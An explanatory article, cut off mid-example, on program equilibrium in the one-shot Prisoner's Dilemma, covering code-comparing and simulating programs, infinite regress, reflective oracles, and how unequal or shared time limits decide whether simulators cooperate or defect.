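# Infinite regress and unequal time limits among programs that simulate each other

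## Programs that choose by reading each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the source code of the other players' programs as input and outputs its player's action. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, largely because they allow cooperation in situations where standard game theory predicts none. A program can, for example, run another program's code to see what it does, then do the same. Two programs that both work this way can simulate each other endlessly, and the time limits that programmers add to stop them can make the programs defect when they were meant to cooperate.

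### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of this work starts from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave a computing version of the story. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both are better off if both open it than if both refuse, but each does best by refusing while the other opens. The following payoffs fit that description (the row player's comes first in each cell):

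| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player does better by defecting, whatever the column player does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

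*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 where the table above has 5, 3, 1 and 0, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses 4, 3, 1 and 0. The order of the four numbers makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, but results that depend on their sizes have to be recalculated for each table.

Howard traced an old argument for cooperating anyway to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in 1966. If both players are fully rational and both know it, they will reason alike and so choose alike. The choice is then between 3 for both and 1 for both, so each should cooperate. Howard found this argument unusual and declined to address the questions it raises about free will and backwards causation. He replaced the rational players with computer programs. For programs, "my opponent is just like me" means exactly that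 the two texts are the same, which a program can check.

### The program game and its equilibria

The two players submit programs p₁ and p₂. Player 1's program takes p₂ as input and returns an action, p₁(p₂), and Player 2's program takes p₁ as input and returns p₂(p₁). Each player receives the payoff in the table for that pair of actions. The actions take effect together, so each program can respond to the other's text but not to its move. Each program can also read or reconstruct its own text. Since a program might never return an action, the rules must cover that case. Tennenholtz admitted only programs without loops, while Rubinstein (1998), in *Computability Restraints*, gave each player a default action.

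A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player's move is to submit a program, so no player can gain by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects. When programs can read each other's code, this equilibrium remains, but there are also others, some of which are cooperative.

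Several people arrived at this setting separately. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, which Howard found only when his own article was about to be printed. Howard credited the underlying idea to the economist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's whole text) written on their foreheads. Rubinstein, following Howard, presented the same construction as a "machine game", and Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium".

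Tennenholtz meant the setting to model software agents that act for a user, such as the simple proxy that bids on someone's behalf in an eBay auction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, list smart contracts, AI agents whose code other agents might be able to inspect, and language models, where the "program" is a prompt that a person writes and the model interprets. They also include some dealings between humans, such as those between institutions that can see each other's rules, or between parties who make their commitments conditional on each other's. Conditional commitments are older than software. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives two examples, a shop's promise to match a competitor's price and a legal contract, which binds each side on condition that it binds the other, and treats program equilibrium as a sophisticated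 relative of these.

These models fit best when someone publishes the code that will act for them. Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed by Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, imagined a charity that lets an AI system decide how much to give to other charities and shows everyone the source code. He added that a deployer can also disclose nothing, and then the models don't apply. Rubinstein claimed only that models like his are meant to clarify the concepts people use in thinking about economic situations, not to predict or advise. He was replying to Herbert Simon, the pioneer of research on bounded rationality, who had complained that the models lacked empirical support.

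### Cooperating only with an exact copy

All four of the early authors found the same cooperative program:

```
ExactCopy(opponent):
    if the opponent's text is identical to my own text:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects or 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 3, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

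Howard's program can check whether an opponent's text matches its own without containing a full copy of itself, which would have to include another copy, and so on. It consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. To test an opponent, the program checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and then repeats that passage in quotation marks. Howard printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC.

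He also worked out how such programs would do in company. Take five programs that always defect and five exact-copy programs, and let each play every other once. With the payoffs in the table above, an always-defecting program meets defection nine times and ends with 9 points. An exact-copy program gets 3 from each of its four twins and 1 from each of the five defectors, which makes 17. (With his own smaller payoffs, Howard got 9 and 13.)

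Tennenholtz then showed that text comparison can support many outcomes besides this one. His general program specifies what each player should do if all the texts match and how to punish any player whose text differs. With it, the players can sustain any payoffs they could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player can always defect. Such results, called folk theorems, usually require the players to repeat the game many times, but Tennenholtz's result needs only one round.

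It is hard to get two people to write the same text. Howard pointed out that someone could copy his program, put a few extra spaces into one line, and adjust the quoted part to match. The new program would recognise its own copies and defect against his. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave an example with different wording: one author writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Each program defects because the texts differ, so both authors get 1 although they had the same idea. Players can settle on a text if they talk beforehand, but people who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart and for several purposes at once, mostly can't. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) judged the exact-copy equilibrium unlikely to come about in practice.

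Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two programs could differ everywhere else and still cooperate. That helps with long programs, but an extra space inside the subroutine still makes the comparison fail. Another option is to give the program a list of approved texts. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) objected that the programmer, rather than the program, then has to work out in advance who deserves cooperation. They wanted programs that could assess an opponent nobody had put on a list.

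### Judging the opponent by what it does

The natural fix is to compare behaviour instead of text, but a literal test for identical behaviour cannot work in every case. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) noted that no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function. Such a test also wouldn't make the two differently worded programs above cooperate, because, as Filan observed in the interview, they compute different functions. When each receives the first program's text as input, the first finds a match and cooperates, while the second finds a difference and defects.

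It is enough to know the narrower fact of what the opponent's program returns when given this program as input. Acting on that answer comes close to the ordinary promise "I'll cooperate if you will". Rubinstein was wary of that promise as a rule of play. If both players adopt it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it, and the rule does not determine which to choose. A program therefore needs a definite procedure for finding the answer, and two appear in the literature.

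One approach is for the program to search for a mathematical proof that the opponent's code, given this program as input, returns "cooperate", and to cooperate only if it finds one. Barasz and colleagues studied a program of this type, which they call FairBot, and showed that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. But Cooper and colleagues stress that if the opponent is something like a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

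The other procedure is simulation, in which the program runs the opponent's code and looks at the result. The code has to run, but no one has to be able to interpret it. Two opponents that act the same way get the same treatment, even if their code is spaced differently.

### The naive simulator

The plainest program of this second type runs the opponent against itself and copies the action that comes back:

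```
NaiveSimulator(opponent):
    action = run opponent with NaiveSimulator as its input
    return action
```

The simplest opponents to try it on ignore their input altogether. Barasz and colleagues call them CooperateBot and DefectBot; they are the unconditional cooperator and the unconditional defector:

```
AlwaysCooperate(opponent):
    return Cooperate

AlwaysDefect(opponent):
    return Defect
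```

Against AlwaysCooperate, the naive simulator runs AlwaysCooperate with the naive simulator's own code as input. The run returns "cooperate", so the naive simulator cooperates. AlwaysCooperate also cooperates in the actual game, and both players get 3. Against AlwaysDefect, the simulated run returns "defect", so the naive simulator defects. Both players get 1, and AlwaysDefect does not manage to exploit the naive simulator.

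The same reasoning applies to any opponent that finishes its run and does not act at random. Such an opponent receives the same input in the simulation as in the actual game, so it returns the same action both times, and the naive simulator always matches it. This rules out the two cells of the table in which one player exploits the other. Defecting always earns more than cooperating against a fixed action, but against the naive simulator, a program that defects earns 1 and a program that cooperates earns 3.

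Howard had already noticed this in 1988. He imagined a program on a fast computer that always has time to work out what a program on a slow computer will do, and then makes the same move. He called this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT and concluded that the slower program does best by cooperating with it, despite the dominance argument for defecting.

Even among these easy opponents, the naive simulator fails to exploit an unconditional cooperator, earning 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider the same behaviour a fault in FairBot, and they designed another proof-based program, PrudentBot, that cooperates only after also proving that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. The naive simulator also fails to get cooperation from an exact-copy program. The exact-copy program defects because the simulator's text differs from its own, the simulator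 copies the defection, and both players get 1.

In each of these cases the simulated run ends, because the opponent either ignores its input or only compares it with a stored text. But if the opponent is another naive simulator, it starts by running the program that is simulating it.

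## Why two programs that simulate each other never finish

Suppose Player 1 submits a naive simulator called A and Player 2 submits a naive simulator called B. Their texts may be identical, or they may differ in spacing or even in programming language. To find Player 1's move, the computer runs A with B's code as input, or A(B) for short. That run produces the following calls:

```
A(B)                        Player 1's actual move
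    B(A)                    depth 1: A simulates B
        A(B)                depth 2: the simulated B simulates A
            B(A)            depth 3
                A(B)        depth 4
                    ...
```

The depth is the number of nested simulations below the program that is really playing. A naive simulator just returns the result of its simulation, so the top call cannot return before the call at depth 1 does, which cannot return before the call at depth 2 does, and so on. The chain has no last call, so no call ever returns an action. On a real computer, each open call also uses some memory, so the program eventually runs out of memory and crashes. Computing Player 2's move fails in the same way, because B(A) starts the same chain one line further down.

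Counting steps proves that A(B) never finishes. Suppose it finished after n steps. Those n steps would include a complete run of B(A), which would include a complete run of A(B), plus at least one step to start each simulation. A(B) would then take more than n steps, which contradicts the assumption.

A faster computer gets further down the chain of simulations but never reaches the end. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes Binmore (1987) on this point. He accepted that a general-purpose computer can predict an opposing machine perfectly once it has the machine's design, but said it can't do this and take part in the game at the same time.

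### Which pairs finish

The naive simulator finishes against an opponent exactly when the opponent finishes against the naive simulator. AlwaysCooperate, AlwaysDefect and the exact-copy program all finish, because none of them runs anything. An opponent can even run simulations of its own, as long as they don't lead back to the start. Take a program called Tester, which runs its opponent against AlwaysDefect and copies the result. Against Tester, the naive simulator A produces this chain:

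```
A(Tester)
    Tester(A)
        A(AlwaysDefect)
            AlwaysDefect(A)  →  Defect
```

Each call returns "defect" to the call above it, and both players defect. Barasz and colleagues use a similar safeguard in their family of proof-based programs, which may examine how an opponent behaves against third programs, but only simpler ones, so the chain of references has to end.

The run never finishes if the opponent needs the naive simulator's answer before it can give its own, whatever the opponent would have done with that answer.

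### Pairs with two consistent outcomes, or none

We can also work out which outcomes are consistent with both programs without running either. Let a be Player 1's action and b Player 2's. If Player 1 submits a program that copies its opponent, then a = b. If Player 2 does the same, then b = a, which adds no further constraint. Like the promise that worried Rubinstein, the two programs allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The payoffs don't determine which occurs, because they are not in the equation.

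Now replace Player 2's program with one that does the opposite of what it sees:

```
Reverser(opponent):
    action = run opponent with Reverser as its input
    if action is Cooperate:
        return Defect
    else:
        return Cooperate
```

With a copier and a reverser, the equations become a = b and b ≠ a, and no pair of actions satisfies both. This case resembles "this sentence is false", which cannot consistently be true or false, while the case of two copiers resembles "this sentence is true", which can consistently be either.

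The table below compares the equations with what happens when the programs run. The "discarder" simulates its opponent, throws away the result and cooperates.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Equations | Consistent outcomes | Does the run finish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | AlwaysCooperate | a = b, b = C | both cooperate | yes |
| Copier | AlwaysDefect | a = b, b = D | both defect | yes |
| Copier | Copier | a = b, b = a | both cooperate; both defect | no |
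| Copier | Reverser | a = b, b ≠ a | none | no |
| Copier | Discarder | a = b, b = C | both cooperate | no |

The copier and the discarder have only one consistent outcome, which a person reading both programs would see immediately. The run still never finishes, because the discarder cannot reach its last line until its simulation returns. The regress therefore comes from the method of simulation and can occur even when the outcome is unambiguous.

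Van der Hoek and colleagues treat the programs as equations to satisfy rather than procedures to run. They call an outcome coherent if each player's action is the one that player's program prescribes, given everything that happens in that outcome. Their programs can also refer to their own actions. If both players submit "cooperate if and only if I cooperate", all four outcomes are coherent. The program "cooperate if and only if I defect" has no coherent outcome against any opponent. They also proved that deciding whether a collection of such programs has a coherent outcome is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

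They did not consider multiple or missing outcomes a flaw, since an ordinary game can also have several Nash equilibria in pure actions, or none. Barasz and colleagues objected that a theory with several answers, or none, does not give a program a procedure to follow. This matters to anyone writing a program that has to play, because a list of the coherent outcomes shows what could happen between two copiers but does not specify what either should return.

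### Why a program cannot always detect the loop

An obvious repair is for the program to check whether a simulation will finish before starting it. No such check can be right about every program. Suppose someone wrote a test, Halts(p, q), that always finishes and correctly reports whether program p finishes when it receives q as input. Anyone could then write this program:

```
Contrary(opponent):
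    if Halts(Contrary, opponent):
        loop forever
    else:
        return Cooperate
```

If the test reports that Contrary finishes, Contrary loops forever, and if it reports that Contrary loops forever, Contrary cooperates and stops. The test is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write it. Computer scientists call the question of whether a program finishes the halting problem. Fallenstein and colleagues make a similar argument about predicting outputs. If a procedure could determine what any program returns, a program could apply it to itself and return something else.

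More computing power doesn't remove the difficulty. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a player with this device could predict an ordinary program but not, in general, an opponent that also uses the device.

A program can still catch some loops. It could run its opponent one instruction at a time, keep a list of the simulations in progress, and stop when a new simulation matches one on the list. With two naive simulators, this works at depth 2, where A(B) appears for the second time. If neither program makes random choices, the repeated call must do what the original did, so the repeat proves that the run will never end. A repeat doesn't prove this for programs that sometimes choose an action at random without simulating, because they can repeat a call and still finish.

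The list also misses any repeat whose text has changed. Suppose B adds one space to its own text before giving it to the simulated A. The simulated A then runs a version of B with one extra space, which adds another, and so on. The regress still never ends, but no call has the same text as an earlier one. The checker could ignore spaces, but B could then rename a variable each time. To ignore every difference that has no effect on behaviour, the checker would have to decide whether two programs compute the same function, which no general procedure can do.

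Comparing source code before simulating doesn't always prevent infinite regress. If a program cooperates with exact copies of itself and simulates every other program, two identical copies will cooperate immediately, but two versions that differ only in spacing will simulate each other forever.

In practice, people use crude checks that only approximate the property they care about. Cooper and colleagues wanted their programs to detect when an opponent's action depends on its private random numbers, which no program can decide in general. Their programs instead check whether the opponent reads those numbers, so they also flag an opponent that reads them but doesn't use them. A crude check for loops can also work well enough, but a copier that detects a loop still has to choose an action, and a = b does not determine one.

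### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to give every such pair a consistent outcome, at least in theory. They imagined an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A program can put questions to it of the form "Is the probability that program M cooperates greater than p?", and M may use the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it follows three rules for every M that is certain to finish:

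- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, at random and with any odds.

The last rule removes the paradoxes. Let M be a program that queries the oracle on whether M's own probability of cooperating is greater than ½, then defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, M would always defect, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, M would always cooperate, and that answer would be wrong too. But if the oracle answers yes with probability ½, M cooperates with probability exactly ½, and the rules then allow either answer.

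The copier and the reverser can use the same oracle instead of simulating each other. Each queries it on whether its opponent's probability of cooperating is greater than ½. The copier cooperates if the answer is yes, and the reverser cooperates if it is no. The only consistent solution is for each to cooperate with probability ½. The oracle's answers to separate queries are independent, so each of the four outcomes in the payoff table has probability ¼, and each player gets (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 on average.

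Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle always exists. Their proof can be pictured with a table that lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question and the probability that each program cooperates. For any such table, the three rules specify which corrected tables are acceptable. An oracle is consistent if its table is an acceptable correction of itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists, provided that neither the space of tables nor the set of acceptable corrections has gaps. Allowing random answers meets this condition. If the oracle could give only definite answers, the correct response about M would jump from yes to no, but the consistent answer is a probability between the two.

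The theorem guarantees a consistent solution but not a good one. Two copiers that use the oracle have three:

1. Both always cooperate, and the oracle always answers yes about each.
2. Both always defect, and the oracle always answers no about each.
3. Each cooperates with probability ½.

The rules allow an oracle that makes both players defect as well as one that makes both cooperate. Taylor later suggested NicerBot, a program that rules out mutual defection by cooperating outright with a small probability.

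The same thing happens with programs that use the oracle to maximise their own payoff. Fallenstein and colleagues designed a question whose answer identifies the better of two actions. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let E be a program that returns "cooperate" with probability

(payoff from cooperating − payoff from defecting + 1) / 2.

The player queries the oracle on whether this probability is greater than ½ and cooperates if the oracle returns yes. Dividing the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs by 5 gives (0.6 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.3 against a cooperator and (0 − 0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.4 against a defector. Both are below ½, so the player defects whatever the opponent does. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that such players always end up in a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle leads to it. If a game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, either can result,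 depending on the oracle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so an oracle that ends the regress does not by itself bring about cooperation, and the players also have to submit programs that reward it.

No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, even if it can flip coins. Suppose one were. A second program could read its code and calculate how likely it is to answer yes to the question "Is the second program's probability of cooperating greater than ½?" The second program could then defect if yes is the likelier answer and cooperate otherwise. Since the second program doesn't act at random, only one answer about it is right, and a reflective oracle would have to give that answer every time. The supposed oracle would give the wrong answer at least half the time. The program M above doesn't cause this problem, because it receives one random answer but not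 the probability of each answer.

According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program can keep revising its answers until they settle on the right ones, though in general no one can tell when that has happened. Other reflective oracles are not limit-computable. The paper also describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify, and this assumption matters for the two copiers. If Player 1's oracle follows the cooperative solution and Player 2's follows the defecting one, Player 1 cooperates and gets 0 while Player 2 defects and gets 5, even though each oracle is consistent on its own.

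### What theorists do with pairs that never finish

Some theorists exclude programs that might never return an action. Tennenholtz did this by banning loops, leaving a small language of assignments, comparisons and if-then-else statements. Fortnow (2008) says in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that the purpose of this restriction is to avoid infinite regress. The naive simulator can't be written in this language because there is no instruction for running the other player's program. Tennenholtz added that in a richer language, every program would have to return an action whatever the other players submit. The naive simulator fails that requirement too, because it never returns an action against itself.

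*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) places the condition on the set of programs instead. It calls a set mutually halting if every program in it finishes when given any program in the set as input, including itself. The naive simulator cannot belong to any such set because it never finishes when given itself.

Giving each run an amount of "fuel", which limits how far it can go, makes the definition of outcomes precise enough for a computer to check proofs about them. A program plays an action if some amount of fuel is enough for the run to return that action. More fuel never changes an action that a run has already returned. For two naive simulators no amount is enough, so the definition assigns them no action. If the fuel runs out, the theorist tries a larger amount, whereas a program that reaches its budget, the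 time limit it sets for its own simulations, plays its timeout default.

Cooper and colleagues allow programs that might not finish, but leave the payoff undefined when they don't. They look for a player's best response only among programs that finish with probability 1 against the other players' programs. Two naive simulators are therefore not an equilibrium, because their payoffs are undefined. The theory also doesn't let a player switch to a program that makes the game run forever, so a player can't gain or lose by doing so.

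Other theorists assign a payoff to a player whose program never finishes. In Fortnow's model, which also penalizes players for computing time, that payoff is zero. If the opponent's program does finish, the opponent gets the highest payoff its action could have earned. Two naive simulators therefore get 0 each, less than the 1 each they would get by defecting. Oesterheld's 2022 note instead allows a default action and suggests defection. Two naive simulators then both defect and get 1 each, which is the worse of the two solutions to a = b. They are not in equilibrium either, because a player who switched to AlwaysCooperate would get 3, since the opponent would copy the cooperation.

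A theorist can stipulate what happens when a program never finishes, but a referee who has to run the programs can't always tell whether that rule applies. However long a program has run without returning an action, it might return one at the next step or run forever. The referee therefore has to limit the number of steps, and so does a program that simulates its opponent.

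## What happens when the time limits differ

A simulator can give itself a budget of steps and, if the budget runs out, play its timeout default, an action that its author chose in advance:

```
LimitedSimulator(opponent):
    run opponent with LimitedSimulator as its input,
        for at most Budget steps
    if the run returned an action:
        return that action
    else:
        return Default
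```

In a 2011 online discussion of Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, one contributor said the surest way to stop programs from simulating each other forever was for a program to cut off its own analysis before reaching the time limit. If the rules allowed 10,000 units of processing, the program would stop its analysis after about 9,500 and use the rest to run a simple strategy. This requires little more than a counter in the loop that runs the opponent's instructions. The contributor also noticed that such limits give opponents a reason to run slowly on purpose.

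With a budget, every simulation ends and each program returns an action. The outcome depends on both programs' budgets and defaults, which may differ.

### Two budgets and two defaults

The model below is an original calculation, not a result from the literature. Player 1 submits a limited simulator called A, and Player 2 submits one called B. Each program's budget covers all the steps it uses for its simulation. Simulating a program is slower than running it directly because the simulator has to look up each instruction first. Suppose the simulation overhead is 2, meaning that simulating one step of the opponent takes two steps. The model omits the few steps needed to start a simulation or return an answer.

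Let B's budget be 1,000 steps. If B times out, it takes 1,000 steps to reach its default, and A needs 2,000 steps to watch that happen. With a budget of 3,000, A has enough:

```
A(B)              budget 3,000, enough for 1,500 steps of B
    B(A)          gives up after 1,000 steps and returns its default
        A(B)      has run for 500 steps when B gives up
```

A receives B's default after 2,000 steps and copies it. In the actual game, B also times out after 1,000 steps, because A needs 2,000 steps to answer and B can simulate only 500 of them. Both players therefore play B's default.

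If A's budget is reduced to 1,500 steps, it runs out when the simulated B has completed only 750 of its 1,000 steps, so A plays its default. B also plays its default, because it has only 1,000 steps and would need 3,000 to simulate A until A's budget runs out.

If A's budget is only 300 steps, A times out early enough for B to simulate A's entire run within 600 steps. B then copies A's default action, so both programs play the same action.

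The outcome changes when A's budget passes 500 and again when it passes 2,000. (Exactly at those points, it depends on the few steps that the model leaves out.) The table shows all four pairs of defaults, with A's payoff first:

| A's default | B's default | A's budget under 500 | A's budget 500 to 2,000 | A's budget over 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | both cooperate (3, 3) | both cooperate (3, 3) | both cooperate (3, 3) |
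| Cooperate | Defect | both cooperate (3, 3) | A cooperates, B defects (0, 5) | both defect (1, 1) |
| Defect | Cooperate | both defect (1, 1) | A defects, B cooperates (5, 0) | both cooperate (3, 3) |
| Defect | Defect | both defect (1, 1) | both defect (1, 1) | both defect (1, 1) |

If both programs have the same default, their budgets don't affect the outcome. Two programs that default to defection always defect against each other, although each would cooperate if its simulation showed the other cooperating. If A's budget is between 500 and 2,000 steps, both programs run out of steps before their simulations finish. Outside that range, the program with the larger budget finishes its simulation, which shows the other defecting only because it ran out of steps.

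If the defaults differ, one player exploits the other in the middle range. Outside that range, both play the default of the program with the smaller budget.

The program with the smaller time limit always times out, whatever the overhead. Suppose it didn't. Its simulation of the other program would then have finished within the smaller limit, so the other program can't have reached its own larger limit, and its simulation must have finished too. Each run would then contain a complete run of the other and take longer than it, which is impossible.

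The program with the larger budget copies the other's default if its budget is large enough to cover the overhead of simulation. If the budgets are N_A and N_B and the overhead factor is s, A copies B's default when N_A > s × N_B, and B copies A's when N_B > s × N_A. If neither condition holds, each program plays its own default. This always happens when the budgets are equal, because simulating a program until it times out takes at least as many steps as the program itself takes, plus a few to start the simulation.

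The width of the middle range depends on the overhead. Many programming languages have a built-in command that runs code almost as fast as it would run directly, so the overhead is close to 1. A simulator that interprets the code one instruction at a time might have an overhead of 20. If both programs have that overhead and B's budget is 1,000, the middle range for A's budget runs from 50 to 20,000. The programs can also use different methods. If A's overhead is 1.1 and B's is 20, A's simulation of B reaches B's default with any budget over 1,100, but B's simulation of A reaches A's default only if A's budget is under 50.

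Raising both budgets by the same factor doesn't change the outcome, since only their ratio matters. With an overhead of 2 and budgets of 1,000 steps, the real program can run 500 steps of its opponent, which can run 250 steps of the next program, and so on. At depth 10, less than one step is left. With budgets of a million steps, the simulations reach about depth 20, but each simulated program now needs a million steps to give up, so none of them gives up before the real program does.

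Raising one program's budget alone can make that program worse off. In the second row of the table, where A defaults to cooperation and B to defection, A gets 3 with a budget of 400 steps, 0 with 600 and 1 with 2,500. In the third row, A gets 1, 5 and 3 with the same budgets. A program's author who doesn't know the opponent's budget can't aim for a particular column, and buying a faster computer might move the program into a worse one.

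### Slow cooperators

A program can also exceed its opponent's budget without any regress, simply because it has a lot to do. The following program cooperates only with opponents that reward cooperation and punish defection, and it needs two simulations to find out:

```
TwoTests(opponent):
    first  = run opponent with AlwaysCooperate as its input
    second = run opponent with AlwaysDefect as its input
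    if first is Cooperate and second is Defect:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Suppose TwoTests plays against A, which now has a budget of 1,000 steps and defaults to defection. A passes both tests because it copies the cooperator and the defector correctly, so TwoTests cooperates. If each test takes 300 steps, TwoTests needs 600 steps to answer, and A needs 1,200 to simulate it. A times out and defects, so Player 1 gets 5 and Player 2 gets 0. If TwoTests had run only the first test, A would have finished simulating it after 600 steps and cooperated, and both players would have got 3. The second test was meant to make TwoTests more careful, but it made the program too slow for A to simulate within its budget.

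TwoTests loses so badly because it never checks how A plays against TwoTests itself. Suppose its author adds a third test, which runs the opponent against the whole new program for up to 3,000 steps. If that run returns an action, the program copies it, and otherwise the program cooperates. A still times out, since the first two tests alone take 1,200 steps, and it defects because it treats a timeout as defection. The third test finishes in 2,000 steps and returns A's defection. The new program copies it, and both players get 1.

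With a budget of 10,000 steps, A would have cooperated with the same opponent. The new program stops its third test after 3,000 steps and cooperates, having taken 3,600 steps in total. A can simulate this in 7,200 steps, so it cooperates too, and both players get 3.

Extra tests require many more steps when the simulated programs run tests of their own. With an overhead of 2, the real program takes 2⁵ = 32 steps to simulate one step at depth 5. If every program runs two simulations instead of one, there are 32 separate runs at that depth, and simulating one step in each takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 steps in total.

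A simulator that has run out of steps cannot distinguish a slow cooperator from a slow defector. Switching A's default to cooperation would solve the problem with TwoTests, but A would then also cooperate with any defector that took more than 500 steps to answer.

### Limits in the rules

So far each program has set its own limit, but a referee may set one as well. A program that uses up its own budget can still return its default, but if it reaches the referee's limit, the referee stops it and the rules determine what happens to the players. A program therefore has to end its simulation before the referee stops it, which is why the 2011 proposal kept 500 of the 10,000 units in reserve.

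If both authors follow that advice, both programs have a budget of 9,500. Equal budgets fall in the middle range, so each program plays its own default, and mixed defaults lead to exploitation. With an overhead of 2, either program can see the other's default only if one author chooses a budget less than half the other's. Giving everyone the same amount of time therefore tends to leave both programs without any information about each other. It also prevents a program from fully simulating an opponent that uses its whole allowance, since simulating 10,000 steps would take 20,000.

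A referee's limit stops the real program, but it doesn't automatically apply to simulated ones. If an author relies on the referee and sets no budget, an opponent's simulation of the program doesn't end. To predict the outcome, the opponent would have to account for how the rules treat a stopped program. Another contributor to the 2011 discussion suggested letting a program record a provisional action at any time, which would count if it later ran out of time. A program could then record its default first and simulate until the referee stopped it.

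### Separate timers and shared clocks

In the model above, every simulated program has its own timer, which starts at zero when that program starts. The programs could instead share one clock that starts with the real program and keeps running through every simulation.

Suppose A gives up when this clock reads 5 seconds and B gives up when it reads 9. In Player 1's run, the real A gives up at 5 seconds and plays its default. In Player 2's run, the real B is simulating A, and the simulated A also gives up at 5 seconds. B copies A's default almost 4 seconds before its own limit, so both players play A's default and the overhead doesn't matter. The middle range has shrunk to limits that are equal or nearly equal, where each real program gives up before it receives an answer.

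But a shared clock also shows a program whether it is really playing. The real program starts when the clock reads zero, and a simulated one starts later. An author can take advantage of this:

```
ClockReader(opponent):
    if the clock reads zero:
        return Defect
    else:
        return Cooperate
```

When a naive simulator runs ClockReader, the simulated copy cooperates because the clock has moved on by the time the simulation starts. The naive simulator then cooperates too, but the real ClockReader defects, so ClockReader gets 5 and the simulator gets 0. A deterministic opponent normally cannot exploit a naive simulator this way, but here the clock is a second input, and it differs between the simulation and the actual game. The simulator could reset the clock to zero for each simulation, but then every program would have its own timer again and the middle range would return.

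A program learns less when its step limit is hidden. It can find out that a simulator has allowed it only a few steps by using them up, but then it has none left to act on what it has learned.

Separate timers are hard to program correctly when one timed simulation contains another. In the software for a 2014 tournament, a timer stopped a simulation by sending an error signal. The outer timer ran out first, but the code for the inner timer caught the signal and handled it as if the inner timer had run out. The simulated program therefore returned its fallback action, cooperation, although the time for simulating it was already up. One participant had written a test program that did the opposite of whatever action it saw in its simulation and cooperated if the simulation timed out. Because of the bug, it defected when it should have cooperated, and it won a 100-round match by 500 points to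 0.

### Steps and seconds

Seconds are easier to measure than steps, because an ordinary computer has a clock but doesn't usually report how many steps a program has taken. But a program completes fewer steps per second inside a simulation than outside one, which changes the results in two ways.

Suppose B gives up after one second on its own timer. When A simulates B at half speed, the simulated B still gives up after one second, having done only half as much work. A therefore needs just over one second, rather than two, to see B's default.

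Second, a simulated program may no longer do what the real one does. Suppose Player 2 submits a version of TwoTests that gives up after one second and then defects. In the actual game its tests take 0.7 seconds, so it finishes them and cooperates. Inside A's simulation they take 1.4 seconds, so the simulated program times out and defects. If A allows three seconds, it sees the simulated program defect within that limit, copies the move, and defects against a program that cooperates. If the timer counted steps instead of seconds, the tests would take the same number of steps in both places.

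Measured time also varies from one run to the next. The organiser of a simulation contest in 2011 found that the software took three to five times as long as usual on about one run in a hundred. In 2013, another organiser tested a ten-second limit and found that stopping an endless loop took about 18 seconds. Variation this large can move a pair of programs from one column of the table to another, so the same two programs might cooperate in one match and defect in the next.

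### Counting levels instead of steps

The programs can avoid timing altogether by limiting the depth of the simulations. Each program receives a number along with its opponent's code, and it hands a number one smaller to the program it simulates:

```
DepthLimited(opponent, n):
    if n is 0:
        return Default
    else:
        return the result of running opponent
            with DepthLimited and n − 1 as its inputs
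```

The result doesn't depend on the speed of the computer or on the simulation overhead. It does depend on whether the starting number is odd or even. If both players start at 3, Player 1's run goes like this:

```
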